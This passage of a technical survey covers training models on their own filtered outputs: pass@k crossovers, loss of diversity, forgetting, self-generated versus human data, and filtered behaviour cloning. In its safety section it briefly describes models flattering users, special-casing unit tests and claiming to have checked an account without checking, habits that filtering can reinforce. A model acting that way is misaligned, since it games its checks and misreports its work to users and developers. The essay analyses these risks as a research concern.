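Training with a filter of similar strength made another agent worse. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after which it solved 15.3% of a 300-task benchmark. The fine-tuned model then attempted each training task six times, and about 6% of the runs succeeded, a filter strength of 2.8 nats. Retraining the original model on these 868 successes and the earlier 491 produced a model that solved only 8.7%. With a more restrictive set of tools, two rounds of training on a model's own successes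 raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 10.0%, but the 32-billion-parameter model only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

Comparing filtered runs with an equal number of randomly chosen ones isolates the filter's effect, which was modest. In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 900 of DeepSeek-V3's runs. Averaged over three training runs, the model solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Verified when all 900 were correct and 14.7% when they were chosen at random. *Dockerless* (2026) used a learned verifier to select the best 4,000 of 16,000 runs (1.4 nats of selection). Training on these gave 60.6% on the same benchmark, compared with 58.2% for a random 4,000. Training on all 16,000 gave 58.8%, no better than the model before training. In *daVinci-Agency*, GLM-4.6 already solved 60.8% of its SWE-bench tasks, and training it on its own filtered runs added one point.

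Selection strength alone doesn't predict these results, since 2.4 nats came with a gain of 9 points and 2.8 nats with a loss of almost 7. One reason is that the filter accepts or rejects a whole run, which may contain dozens of steps. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that successful runs keep their detours and unsupported guesses, and that the filter doesn't favor shorter runs. Failed runs can also contain useful steps, which the filter discards.

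## Lost diversity and forgetting: how far the model moves

Distribution drift takes two main forms. The model's outputs lose variety, which makes repeated attempts at a problem fail together, and the model forgets, losing skill at tasks outside the training set. Researchers have measured both, but mostly after online reinforcement learning, which draws fresh samples from the current model at every step. They have studied filtered fine-tuning much less.

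### What pass@k can detect

The usual test for lost variety compares pass@k before and after training. If pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k falls below the base model's, the two curves cross. The trained model succeeds on more of its attempts but solves fewer problems when given many attempts at each.

Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on 2% of attempts, and training raises that rate to 10% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 5%, but pass@64 falls from 73% to 50%. The base model overtakes the trained one at 33 attempts per problem.

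To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ samples contain at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k registers variety only where it affects success. A model that solved every problem in one fixed way would score 100% at every k.

An accurate pass/fail filter can't cause a crossover by itself. On any problem that the base model sometimes solves, all the kept outputs are right, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would have a pass@k of 100%. If coverage falls, the training step must be the cause, for example through overfitting to a few samples or side effects on problems for which the filter kept nothing.

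### Crossovers after reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models caught up and passed them as k grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results at large k. The researchers read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school maths questions it had answered correctly at least once, and found at least one soundly reasoned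 solution for 24 of them.

Two of their checks bear on the cause. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, which improved pass@k only slightly. Adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so keeping a model close to the original doesn't necessarily preserve variety.

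Later work found many of these crossovers to be statistically weak. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so their errors are correlated and separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's criterion requires a significant lead at some smaller k and a significant deficit at some larger one, both judged using a single confidence band for the whole curve. Only one of nine public models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, met this criterion. It did so narrowly, and failed after a correction for the number of models tested.

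The token limit strongly affected the results. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit causes more of them to be marked wrong. One 1.5-billion-parameter model, tested on the same 1,000 problems each time, showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a significant one at 32,000. Yang then tested four models at 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the study's other problem sets. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models crossed over, leading their base by 7.6 and 11.4 points at one attempt but trailing it by about 2 points at 128. Neither of the two 7-billion-parameter models showed a significant loss.

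In both of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the deficit at 128 attempts came from 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did. Yang shows that the crossover disappears without these problems, but at k = 128 it had to, because only such problems can count against the trained model. The failed attempts are better evidence, since over 99% of the trained models' attempts at these problems ended normally with a stated answer, and more than half gave the same wrong answer to a given problem. Training also had very different effects on problems of equal initial difficulty. The base model solved two competition problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, but one of the trained models solved the first problem 105 times and the second not at all.

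This pattern lowers pass@k even when average accuracy on hard problems improves, because at large k, coverage falls more when one problem's success rate drops to zero than it rises when another's doubles. Any training that moves the success rates of similar problems in different directions has this effect, whatever its loss function.

### Sharpening

Many researchers describe reinforcement learning as "sharpening", meaning that it concentrates a model on solutions it could already produce. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as shifting probability towards the responses that score highest on a measure computed from the model itself, such as the probability it assigns to each response. One of their methods draws $N$ responses per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the most probable one, without any outside check. This can still improve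 accuracy because right responses tend to be more probable than wrong ones, and a model's most probable long response is hard to find even though any given response is easy to score. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the method works when the base model gives good responses enough probability to be sampled.

Filtering by outcome has a different effect from sharpening by probability. Suppose a model answers a short question correctly in three ways, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, and gives one wrong answer 25% of the time. A pass/fail filter removes all wrong answers and leaves the correct ones at 57%, 29% and 14%. Sharpening, taken to its limit, leaves only the 25% wrong answer because it is the most likely. Yang's 33 problems look more like sharpening, since in half of those examined the repeated wrong answer was also the base model's most common mistake.

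Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for sharpening at the level of single tokens. They had a base model write solutions and recorded where a version trained by reinforcement learning would have chosen a different next token. It did so at only 1% to 4% of positions, and its choice was almost always among the base model's top five. When they substituted the trained model's token at just those positions, the base model matched the trained model's score exactly. This was nearly inevitable, because using the trained model's token wherever the two disagree reproduces the trained model's output.

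Small changes to tokens can also produce large changes in behaviour. If a 1,000-token solution differs at 20 positions, and the base model would have chosen each new token 30% of the time, the base model would make all 20 choices about once in 29 billion attempts. So the finding fits the view that reinforcement learning reuses what a model can already do, but it doesn't show that the base model would produce the same solutions in any practical number of samples.

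### Variety after filtered fine-tuning

There is a theoretical reason to expect less narrowing from filtered fine-tuning. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model toward the base model's distribution restricted to outputs that pass the filter. The supervised loss mainly penalizes the model for assigning too little probability to outputs in that distribution, so with unlimited data the model would have to retain every solution method that passes.

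Real training sets are small. If a model uses one method in a tenth of its correct solutions to a problem, and the developer keeps four of those solutions, the method will be missing from all four about two times in three. The rest of the time it is over-represented, so its average share across many problems doesn't change. But a model that memorizes its examples will use only one method for most problems.

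The most direct measurements come from *Is it RL or Data?*, which compares filtered fine-tuning and GRPO on counting problems. In the figures below, the first column covers 300 test problems, and the other two cover the first 100 of them.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Accuracy of a single sample | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| Filtered, easy problems | 53.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% |
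| Filtered, mixed problems | 54.4% | 84.9% | 96.3% |
| Filtered, sometimes-solved problems, one round | 51.2% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| Filtered, sometimes-solved problems, three rounds | 58.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO (range over three problem sets) | 70.1–77.1% | 87.4–92.7% | 95.7–96.7% |
| Reward for stating any answer | 60.3% | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| Random reward | 33.6% | 74.7% | 91.0% |

All the trained models solved fewer problems in 64 attempts than the base model. The filtered models and GRPO solved only one to four fewer per hundred, which is too small a gap to establish a crossover by Yang's standard. The two control runs, whose rewards ignored correctness, fell short by at least as much, so part of the loss may come from training of any kind rather than from selecting correct answers.

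*Is it RL or Data?* also cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that separated the two parts of reinforcement learning, reinforcing correct samples and penalizing incorrect ones. The first alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k. This method is closer to filtered fine-tuning than ordinary GRPO is, and the result fits the earlier point that training only on successes takes probability away from correct solutions the model hasn't yet sampled.

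Supervised training doesn't always narrow a model. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and, separately, with ordinary fine-tuning on reference solutions to 1,405 problems. Each model then made up to 4,096 attempts at each of the hardest of 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, although only one of these crossovers was statistically reliable. The supervised model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts.

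| Model | Distinct answers per problem (256 samples) | Share giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 18.2 | 51% |
| Supervised | 8.6 | 69% |
| GRPO | 4.0–4.4 | 83–85% |

Some of this convergence is desirable, because a model that is right more often gives fewer distinct answers. The supervised model also improved less with one attempt, by 12 points versus 23 for one of the GRPO models. Its training solutions came from outside the model, so they could add methods it lacked. Yue and colleagues found the same advantage in a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, which outperformed its base model at every k. Neither result shows what happens when a model trains on its own filtered samples.

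### Repeated rounds

Small losses can accumulate over repeated rounds. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) studied repeated post-training on problem-solving tasks, including repeated supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on standard benchmarks rose, but the variety of the models' outputs and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined, which the paper calls "self-improvement reversal". This is a reason not to judge expert iteration by pass@1 alone. The study doesn't separate the filter's effect from model collapse.

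The three-round run in *Is it RL or Data?* showed no such reversal. Its pass@64 was slightly higher than after one round, and single-sample accuracy rose by seven points. Three rounds may be too few to show one, since in experiments by Xiong and colleagues shrinking variety slowed training only at around iteration 100. Loss of variety can therefore also limit later accuracy gains, because the filter can only select from what the model still produces.

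### Two earlier cases

The debate about variety began before reasoning models. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on summarization and instruction following. The PPO models handled inputs unlike their training data better than the supervised models did, especially when the difference was large, but their outputs were much less varied. The study used best-of-n only to choose among the supervised model's samples when answering. It didn't train a model on the chosen samples, so it doesn't measure drift from best-of-n distillation.

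A better-known case is text-davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer janus, showed that the model repeatedly gave nearly the same reply to open questions such as whether bugs are real. When asked for a random number, it strongly favoured a few. Janus attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later added a correction saying that the model had not been trained that way. According to OpenAI, it was fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

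In the corrected story, text-davinci-002 narrowed strongly after supervised training on partly filtered data, but this doesn't show that the filter caused the narrowing. OpenAI didn't publish a matching model trained on unrated outputs, or an acceptance rate that would help show how strong the selection was. The demonstrations may also have had a uniform style. OpenAI said that models of this type learned from the best completions of "all of our models", so if any of those had been through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their narrowness by imitation.

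### Forgetting other tasks

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks that included common sense, general knowledge and coding. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare methods at equal accuracy on the new task. GRPO left scores on the six benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised training on answers from outside the model reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on them.

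The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, which the researchers could train to convergence, it explained 96%, compared with 34% for the total change in the network's weights. The classifier had to tell odd digits from even ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. This let the researchers calculate which correct labelling was closest to the network's existing behaviour. Supervised training on that labelling caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training target matters more than the algorithm.

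Filtering a model's own outputs produces exactly this kind of nearest target. Let $q^*$ be the filtered distribution and $q$ any other distribution whose outputs all pass. On passing outputs $q^*(y)=\pi_0(y)/p$, so

$$D(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=D(q\,\|\,q^*)+\log\frac1p$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when $q=q^*$. So the distribution the filter produces is, by this measure, the closest to the base of all distributions whose outputs always pass.

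However, $\log(1/p)$ can't be used in the forgetting curve, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's outputs. KL in that direction grows without limit as a model stops producing outputs that the original often produced, including wrong ones. If a model's pass rate rises from 3/8 to 99%, the divergence used for selection strength can be as low as 0.92 nats, while the one used to predict forgetting is at least 2.2 nats. If the failure rate falls to one in 10,000, the minimum for predicting forgetting rises to 5.1 nats, while the minimum for selection strength barely changes. Both directions predicted forgetting well in the image classifier, but their values aren't interchangeable.

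Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether GRPO forgets less because it penalizes wrong samples. They trained one model only on correct samples that it generated itself throughout training, and it behaved much like GRPO. A method that penalized wrong answers but took its data from elsewhere forgot about as much as supervised training. Training on the model's own fresh samples therefore seems to matter more than negative examples.

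Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually draws its samples only once. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested that version on four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled answers from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained for two epochs on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. At similar gains on the target task, these models lost significantly more on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks, than models trained with GRPO. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then did not reach the same accuracy even after ten epochs.

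This seems to contradict the proof that a filtered distribution is the closest target. Chen and colleagues explain the forgetting with a simulation in which the supervised loss makes a model cover new data by moving probability away from what it had already learned. In their simulation the new data lay outside the model's existing distribution, which isn't true of a model's own correct answers, so overfitting to a few fixed samples seems a more likely cause here. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch substantially reduced forgetting, which fits this explanation, and took much less computation than drawing them at every step.

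Developers who resample often to protect a model's other skills also add rounds of selection. The extra rounds do little harm when an accurate pass/fail test selects the outputs, but with best-of-n ranking, each round strengthens the selection further.

Training on samples drawn once does not always cause forgetting. In *Is it RL or Data?*, training on counting problems raised accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, from 88.0% to about 91% or 92%. Rewarding the model merely for stating an answer raised it to 93.2%, so the improvement probably comes from tidier formatting rather than better maths. GSM8K is also only one test, and it is related to the training task, so the model may still have got worse at other tasks.

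Some of this movement is also avoidable. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* over-trained a model by reinforcement learning on a fixed batch of samples, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original under a limit on KL divergence. The copy performed as well as the over-trained model or better, with a much smaller divergence. Akgül and colleagues limited the movement more directly, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B only at the few positions where it was most uncertain about the next token and penalizing any change elsewhere. Training this way on correct samples alone raised its score on a maths benchmark from 29.8% to 39.8%, about half of the gain from full reinforcement learning.

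## Self-generated samples compared with human demonstrations

An outcome filter treats a correct solution the same whether a person or the model wrote it, but the two can have very different effects in training. In most direct comparisons, a model learns more from its own correct solutions than from human ones and keeps more of its existing abilities. Human solutions, however, come from a source whose behaviour people understand better.

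### ReST-EM

In 2023, researchers at Google tested whether models could improve without human-written solutions on tasks where a program can check the result. Their method, ReST-EM, is expert iteration with a pass/fail filter. They applied it to PaLM 2 models of different sizes, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem or 64 to each programming problem. The researchers kept up to ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on these solutions.

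The resulting models beat models fine-tuned on the datasets' human-written solutions, and the advantage was clearest for the largest model, PaLM 2-L. On MATH, the reported improvement was 5.9 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.3 for PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it was 5.6 points for a coding version of PaLM 2-S and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. In Yuan and colleagues' earlier tests, by contrast, gains shrank as models grew, probably because the largest model had memorized much of its training set.

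Returns from further rounds diminished quickly. PaLM 2-L scored 41.0% on MATH after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate coding test. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting. The extra rounds on MATH still helped, since a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%. Restarting from the original model each round, instead of continuing from the previous round's model, gave similar results on APPS but clearly better ones on HumanEval.

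After ReST-EM training, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k tested, usually with the largest lead at k = 1, so it did not show the loss of coverage that some reinforcement-learning studies report. Its accuracy with a majority vote over 64 solutions rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. Training on maths or code caused no major loss on 23 other reasoning tasks. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam, the maths model outscored every model in the comparison except GPT-4.

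The main comparison with human data was uneven, because the model could supply ten solutions to a problem for which people had supplied one. The researchers therefore ran another comparison with one solution per problem, using the roughly 5,000 MATH problems the model had solved at least once. Training on a randomly chosen correct model solution still beat training on the human solution. Using more samples and rounds on the same problems improved the result further, so quantity explains part of the original advantage but not all. This test leaves out the problems the model never solved, for which human solutions are most useful.

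### Other comparisons of human and model solutions

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, compared sources of training data for models already trained to follow instructions. They trained Llama 3 8B on MATH or on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, then tested it on the same task and several others. The changes below are percentages of the model's original scores.

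| Training data | MBPP | Other tasks after MBPP | MATH | Other tasks after MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | −2.2% | −34.7% | −17.8% | −14.1% |
| Human solutions, reworded by the model | −9.6% | −5.3% | +4.8% | −1.1% |
| The model's own correct solutions | +1.6% | +3.1% | +9.6% | +0.3% |
| Human solutions, unlikely tokens masked | +3.2% | −0.2% | +6.4% | −0.3% |

Fine-tuning on human solutions made the model worse even at the task they demonstrated, but much of this damage depended on the training settings. With a learning rate 200 times lower, human MBPP solutions raised the MBPP score by 1.3% and lowered the other scores by only 1.6%.

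Models may learn less from human solutions because people write tersely, which teaches a model to skip its working. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested this with GPT-4's solutions to 1,000 algebra problems. Mistral-7B scored 20.6% after training on the human solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's, which were about twice as long. A prompt for still more detail made GPT-4's solutions more than a third longer, but the score after training on them fell to 23.9%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Training on the human algebra solutions also cut Mistral's score on GSM8K from 41.3% to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's raised it to 55.3%.

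Model-written answers have a smaller advantage, or none, on tasks that need little written reasoning. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* reports 2025 tests on HellaSwag, where a model must choose sensible sentence endings. Mistral scored 77.6% after training on correct labels alone, but 64.1% after training on GPT-4's answers.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compares human-written and model-generated solutions as training data for Qwen2.5-32B. Former competition mathematicians solved 50 problems and recorded their thinking in detail, then revised the solutions three times to make the reasoning easier to follow. After training on any of the four versions, the model solved only 3.9% to 5.5% of a set of competition problems. It solved 19.3% after training on solutions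 to the same 50 problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, although these were only slightly longer than the human ones. Training on thousands of correct solutions from an instruction-tuned version of the same model gave 11% to 12%.

Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' varied styles made their solutions harder to learn from. Having a model edit the final human version raised the score from 4.5% to as much as 10.0%. Correctness seems to have mattered less than style here, since training on 50 of QwQ's wrong solutions worked about as well as training on 50 correct ones (21.2%).

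Training a model on its own samples doesn't always cause less forgetting than training it on a stronger model's. Chen and colleagues trained two small models on three tasks, using either their own correct answers or correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models trained on their own answers stayed closer to their starting points in five of the six comparisons, but forgot less in only three.

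### Why a model's own text moves it less

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Its reciprocal is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. In Wu and colleagues' MBPP data, human solutions had a perplexity of 4.83 for Llama 3 8B, and the model's own correct solutions had one of 1.16. The mean token probabilities were therefore about 21% and 86%.

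A language model converts a raw score $z$ for each possible token into probabilities. When the next token in the training text is $y_t$, the supervised loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(y_t)}{\partial z_{y_t}}=1-\pi(y_t)$$

With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the target token's logit is one minus the token's probability, or 0.14 for a token with a probability of 86% and 0.79 for one with a probability of 21%. Many of the unlikely tokens in a model's own samples appear by chance, so their updates tend to cancel across many samples, as they do in unfiltered training. Unlikely tokens in human text often follow a consistent pattern. If a textbook always writes "we have that" where the model would write "then", every example pushes the model toward the textbook's phrasing.

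*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most forgetting to positions where the model strongly predicts one token but the training text contains another. Model-generated data rarely include such tokens, because the model seldom samples a token when it strongly predicts a different one. Excluding these tokens from the loss nearly eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests.

The last row of the table above comes from a similar experiment. Wu and colleagues masked every token in the human solutions that the model gave a probability below 40%, about a fifth to a quarter of all tokens. The results were close to those from the model's own solutions, and masking took minutes of computation instead of many hours. This suggests that likelihood explains much of the advantage of self-generated data, but two other results complicate that explanation. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, masking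 a random quarter of tokens provided most of the benefit, reducing the performance loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%. Masking unlikely tokens eliminated that loss but left the MBPP score unchanged, so the model may have forgotten little partly because it learned little.

Likelihood also affects whether a model can follow the reasoning it has been shown. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes correct solutions from "reachable" ones, in which the student model could plausibly have produced each step itself. During training, the student predicts each step from the demonstrator's earlier steps, but at test time it continues from its own. If it has a 98% chance of staying on the demonstrated path at each step, it has only a 36% chance of staying on it for 50 steps. Once it leaves the path, it may face situations that the training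 data never covered.

Du and colleagues noticed another problem with human solutions while revising theirs. People usually write up a solution after finding it, so they often state a conclusion before the steps that led to it. A model trained on such text has to produce the conclusion before writing the steps that support it.

### When unfamiliar text is worth learning from

Text to which a model already assigns high probability may contain little new information for it. When a model is trained on its own samples, the only new information is which samples passed the filter. A pass/fail filter that accepts half of them adds only 0.69 nats per solution. A human or a stronger model can supply a step that the model being trained would almost never generate.

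Researchers disagree about how to balance familiar and novel training data. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) describes GRAPE, a method that chooses, from several responses, the one whose tokens are most likely on average under the student model. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that choosing reasoning steps this way discards a teacher's most valuable contributions, such as unexpected ways to break down a problem, because they are unfamiliar to the student.

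The better source seems to depend on what the student can already do. *π²* (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to answer questions about long documents. When the model was set to reason briefly, training on its own reasoning raised its average score from 38.0 to 42.4, about the same as training on a larger model's reasoning (42.2). Its own traces brought no improvement when it was set to reason at length. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well guidance from different teachers pointed students towards successful answers. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, guidance from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution was two to three times better aligned with success than guidance from outside teachers. An outside teacher was best on one of the tests for a student with 1.7 billion parameters.

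A model asked to reword human solutions, as a compromise between the two kinds of data, may be unable to put a step it doesn't understand into its own words. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) found that, on harder maths problems, reworded solutions contained a much larger share of tokens to which the base model gave low probability, and training on them worked less well. In Wu and colleagues' tests, training on reworded MATH solutions lowered the Gemma model's score on MATH by 28.8%.

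In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give a demonstration to one copy of the model, which acts as the teacher. The student writes its own attempts and learns from the teacher's guidance on them. This method gave higher accuracy on new tasks than ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, with much less forgetting.

### Which source is safer to filter

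The safety bound for filtering is proportional to the rate of harm in the base distribution. If a model discloses passwords in one in 10,000 conversations after its earlier training, and support staff do so in one in a million, the bound for the same filter is 100 times higher for the model's conversations.

The trained model also has to reproduce the filtered distribution, and it can do this more accurately with its own samples than with human text. A model trained on human text may learn the wording without the behaviour behind it. For example, staff who write "I've checked your account" have normally checked it, but a model trained on that sentence may write it without checking anything.

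Human demonstrators have limited skill, and they make mistakes, cut corners and sometimes lie. But employers have long experience of how people behave in a given job, and can question them about it. A model's own samples reflect its earlier training. If reinforcement learning has taught the model to flatter users or special-case unit tests, its samples will already show those habits, and a filter that rewards them will strengthen them. Expert iteration can strengthen them further in every round, whereas the distribution of human demonstrations stays fixed.

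The small updates that make self-generated data attractive therefore preserve a model's bad habits along with its skills. Training on human demonstrations that lack a bad habit makes the habit less likely, even when the filter can't detect it. Masking unlikely tokens could remove this correction, because a model with a strong bad habit assigns low probability to the human tokens that contradict it, so the mask discards them.

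Self-generated data have one clear advantage for safety testing. A developer can draw a million samples from a model and count how often a particular harm occurs, but can't easily collect another million conversations from the same staff. This helps only with harms the developer thinks to look for and can recognize.

A model fine-tuned on another model's outputs picks up that model's habits. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on text from one model or several, then measured how well they predicted human-written text. The models trained on a single source did worse than those trained on several, and the smaller single-source model did worse than it had before fine-tuning. A developer who trusts the base distribution because it resembles human behaviour would have less reason to trust that smaller model after fine-tuning, even if every example had passed the filter.

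## Keeping only the human demonstrations that succeeded

In filtered behaviour cloning, a developer records many human attempts at a task, ranks them by result and trains only on the best, to avoid imitating failed attempts. Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict a demonstrator's next action from the situation. Each recorded attempt is an episode, and its return is the total reward it earned. Any mistakes in an accepted episode stay in the training data, as with the software agents' runs.

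The method comes from robotics and games. Researchers there use it as a baseline for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a fixed set of recorded attempts and their rewards, without any new attempts.

### Results against full imitation and offline reinforcement learning

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on all episodes, with each episode's return as an extra input. At test time, the user conditions the network on a high return, and it predicts the actions that usually accompanied one. To test whether this amounted to imitating the best episodes, the paper also cloned only the top 10%, 25% or 40%. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) made similar comparisons. Both papers used CQL as a baseline from offline reinforcement learning. CQL estimates the long-run value of each action and is deliberately pessimistic about actions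 that the recordings don't cover.

| Task | Study | Episodes kept | Imitating all | Imitating kept | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking | Emmons and colleagues | top 10% | 39.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Maze navigation | Emmons and colleagues | all successes | 16.7 | 41.4 | 50.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | Emmons and colleagues | top 10% | 51.5 | 36.7 | 48.2 |
| Walking and reaching | Chen and colleagues | top 10% | 39.5 | 56.7 | 43.5 |
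| Pong (Atari) | Chen and colleagues | top 10% | 85.2 | 2.5 | 111.9 |
| Fetching a key to open a door | Chen and colleagues | successes, about 3% | 1.4 | 69.9 | 13.1 |

The last row gives success rates in per cent. In the other rows, 100 is the score of an expert or a professional player. Where CQL has two results, the table gives the better one.

Filtering helped most when the recordings mixed good and bad play. In the walking and reaching tasks, when the recordings came from a single agent of middling skill, training on the top tenth gave an average score of 60, compared with 61 for the full set. When the recordings covered an agent's whole training history, filtering raised the average from 19 to 54.

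Only the kitchen recordings came from people, and they show that filtering can fail by discarding too much data. In one of the three kitchen datasets, every demonstrator had completed all the tasks, so keeping only the top tenth could gain little and discarded most of a small dataset. The score fell from 65.0 to 4.0. A pass/fail filter would have kept everything. In another, only some demonstrators had done the desired tasks in sequence, and filtering raised the score from 38.0 to 66.0.

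*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports a much larger test on human games of StarCraft II. A network that imitated 2.8 million recordings beat a strong built-in opponent in 84% of games. Training on only the 65,000 recordings by highly rated players lowered this to 65%, and keeping only those players' wins lowered it to 51%. The best result, 89%, came from imitating all the recordings and then fine-tuning on 22,000 wins by top players. Each figure comes from a single training run. Fine-tuning a language model on filtered demonstrations also puts broad imitation before selective imitation, so the loss of data should do less harm than it does when a model is trained on the selected episodes alone.

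A mild filter can be enough to raise success rates substantially. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) kept only the successful episodes from two simulated robot tasks, which were 16% of the episodes in one task and 18% in the other (1.8 and 1.7 nats of selection). Success rates rose from 46% to 94% in the first task and from 45% to 84% in the second, slightly better than Decision Transformer's. These episodes were recorded from partly trained agents rather than humans. Earlier work they cite found that plain cloning already does well on the same benchmark's human recordings, so filtering has less room to improve results there.

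### Agents that operate computers

Developers now use the same filter for language-model agents that do tasks by clicking and typing. *WebSTAR* (2025) describes keeping only successful runs, mostly produced by models, as the dominant strategy for such agents. *Digi-Q* (2025) trained phone-operating agents on about 2,300 runs by an earlier model. In four comparisons, agents that imitated only the successful runs scored 2.5 to 5.9 points lower than agents trained with an offline reinforcement-learning method.

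In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 recordings of people using desktop computers. Reviewers rejected some and graded the rest for clear goals, diversity and complexity, but the demonstrators did not have to get every step right. A language model marked the wrong or redundant steps, and training skipped those steps while keeping the later corrections. The largest resulting model completed 45.0% of the tasks on a standard computer-use test. That result reflects many design choices, including written reasoning that a language model added to each step, so it can't show how a stricter filter would have performed.

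### When success is partly luck

Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble earns 10 with probability 0.2 and loses 5 otherwise, for an average of −2. The safe action always earns 1. If a developer keeps only episodes that earned more than 5, the dataset contains only winning gambles. However many episodes the developer collects, a network that imitates this dataset gambles every time and averages −2, while the demonstrators averaged −0.5.

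The general rule, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive for conditioning on return, is that selection multiplies each action's probability by its relative chance of passing:

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a)=\pi_0(a)\,\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid a)}{p}$$

For the gamble, this is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1. If the developer breaks ties between safe episodes at random, the average result then depends on how many episodes they keep.

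| Episodes kept | Share that are gambles | Average result of imitating them |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 100% | −2.0 |
| Top 20% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Top 30% | 33% | 0.0 |
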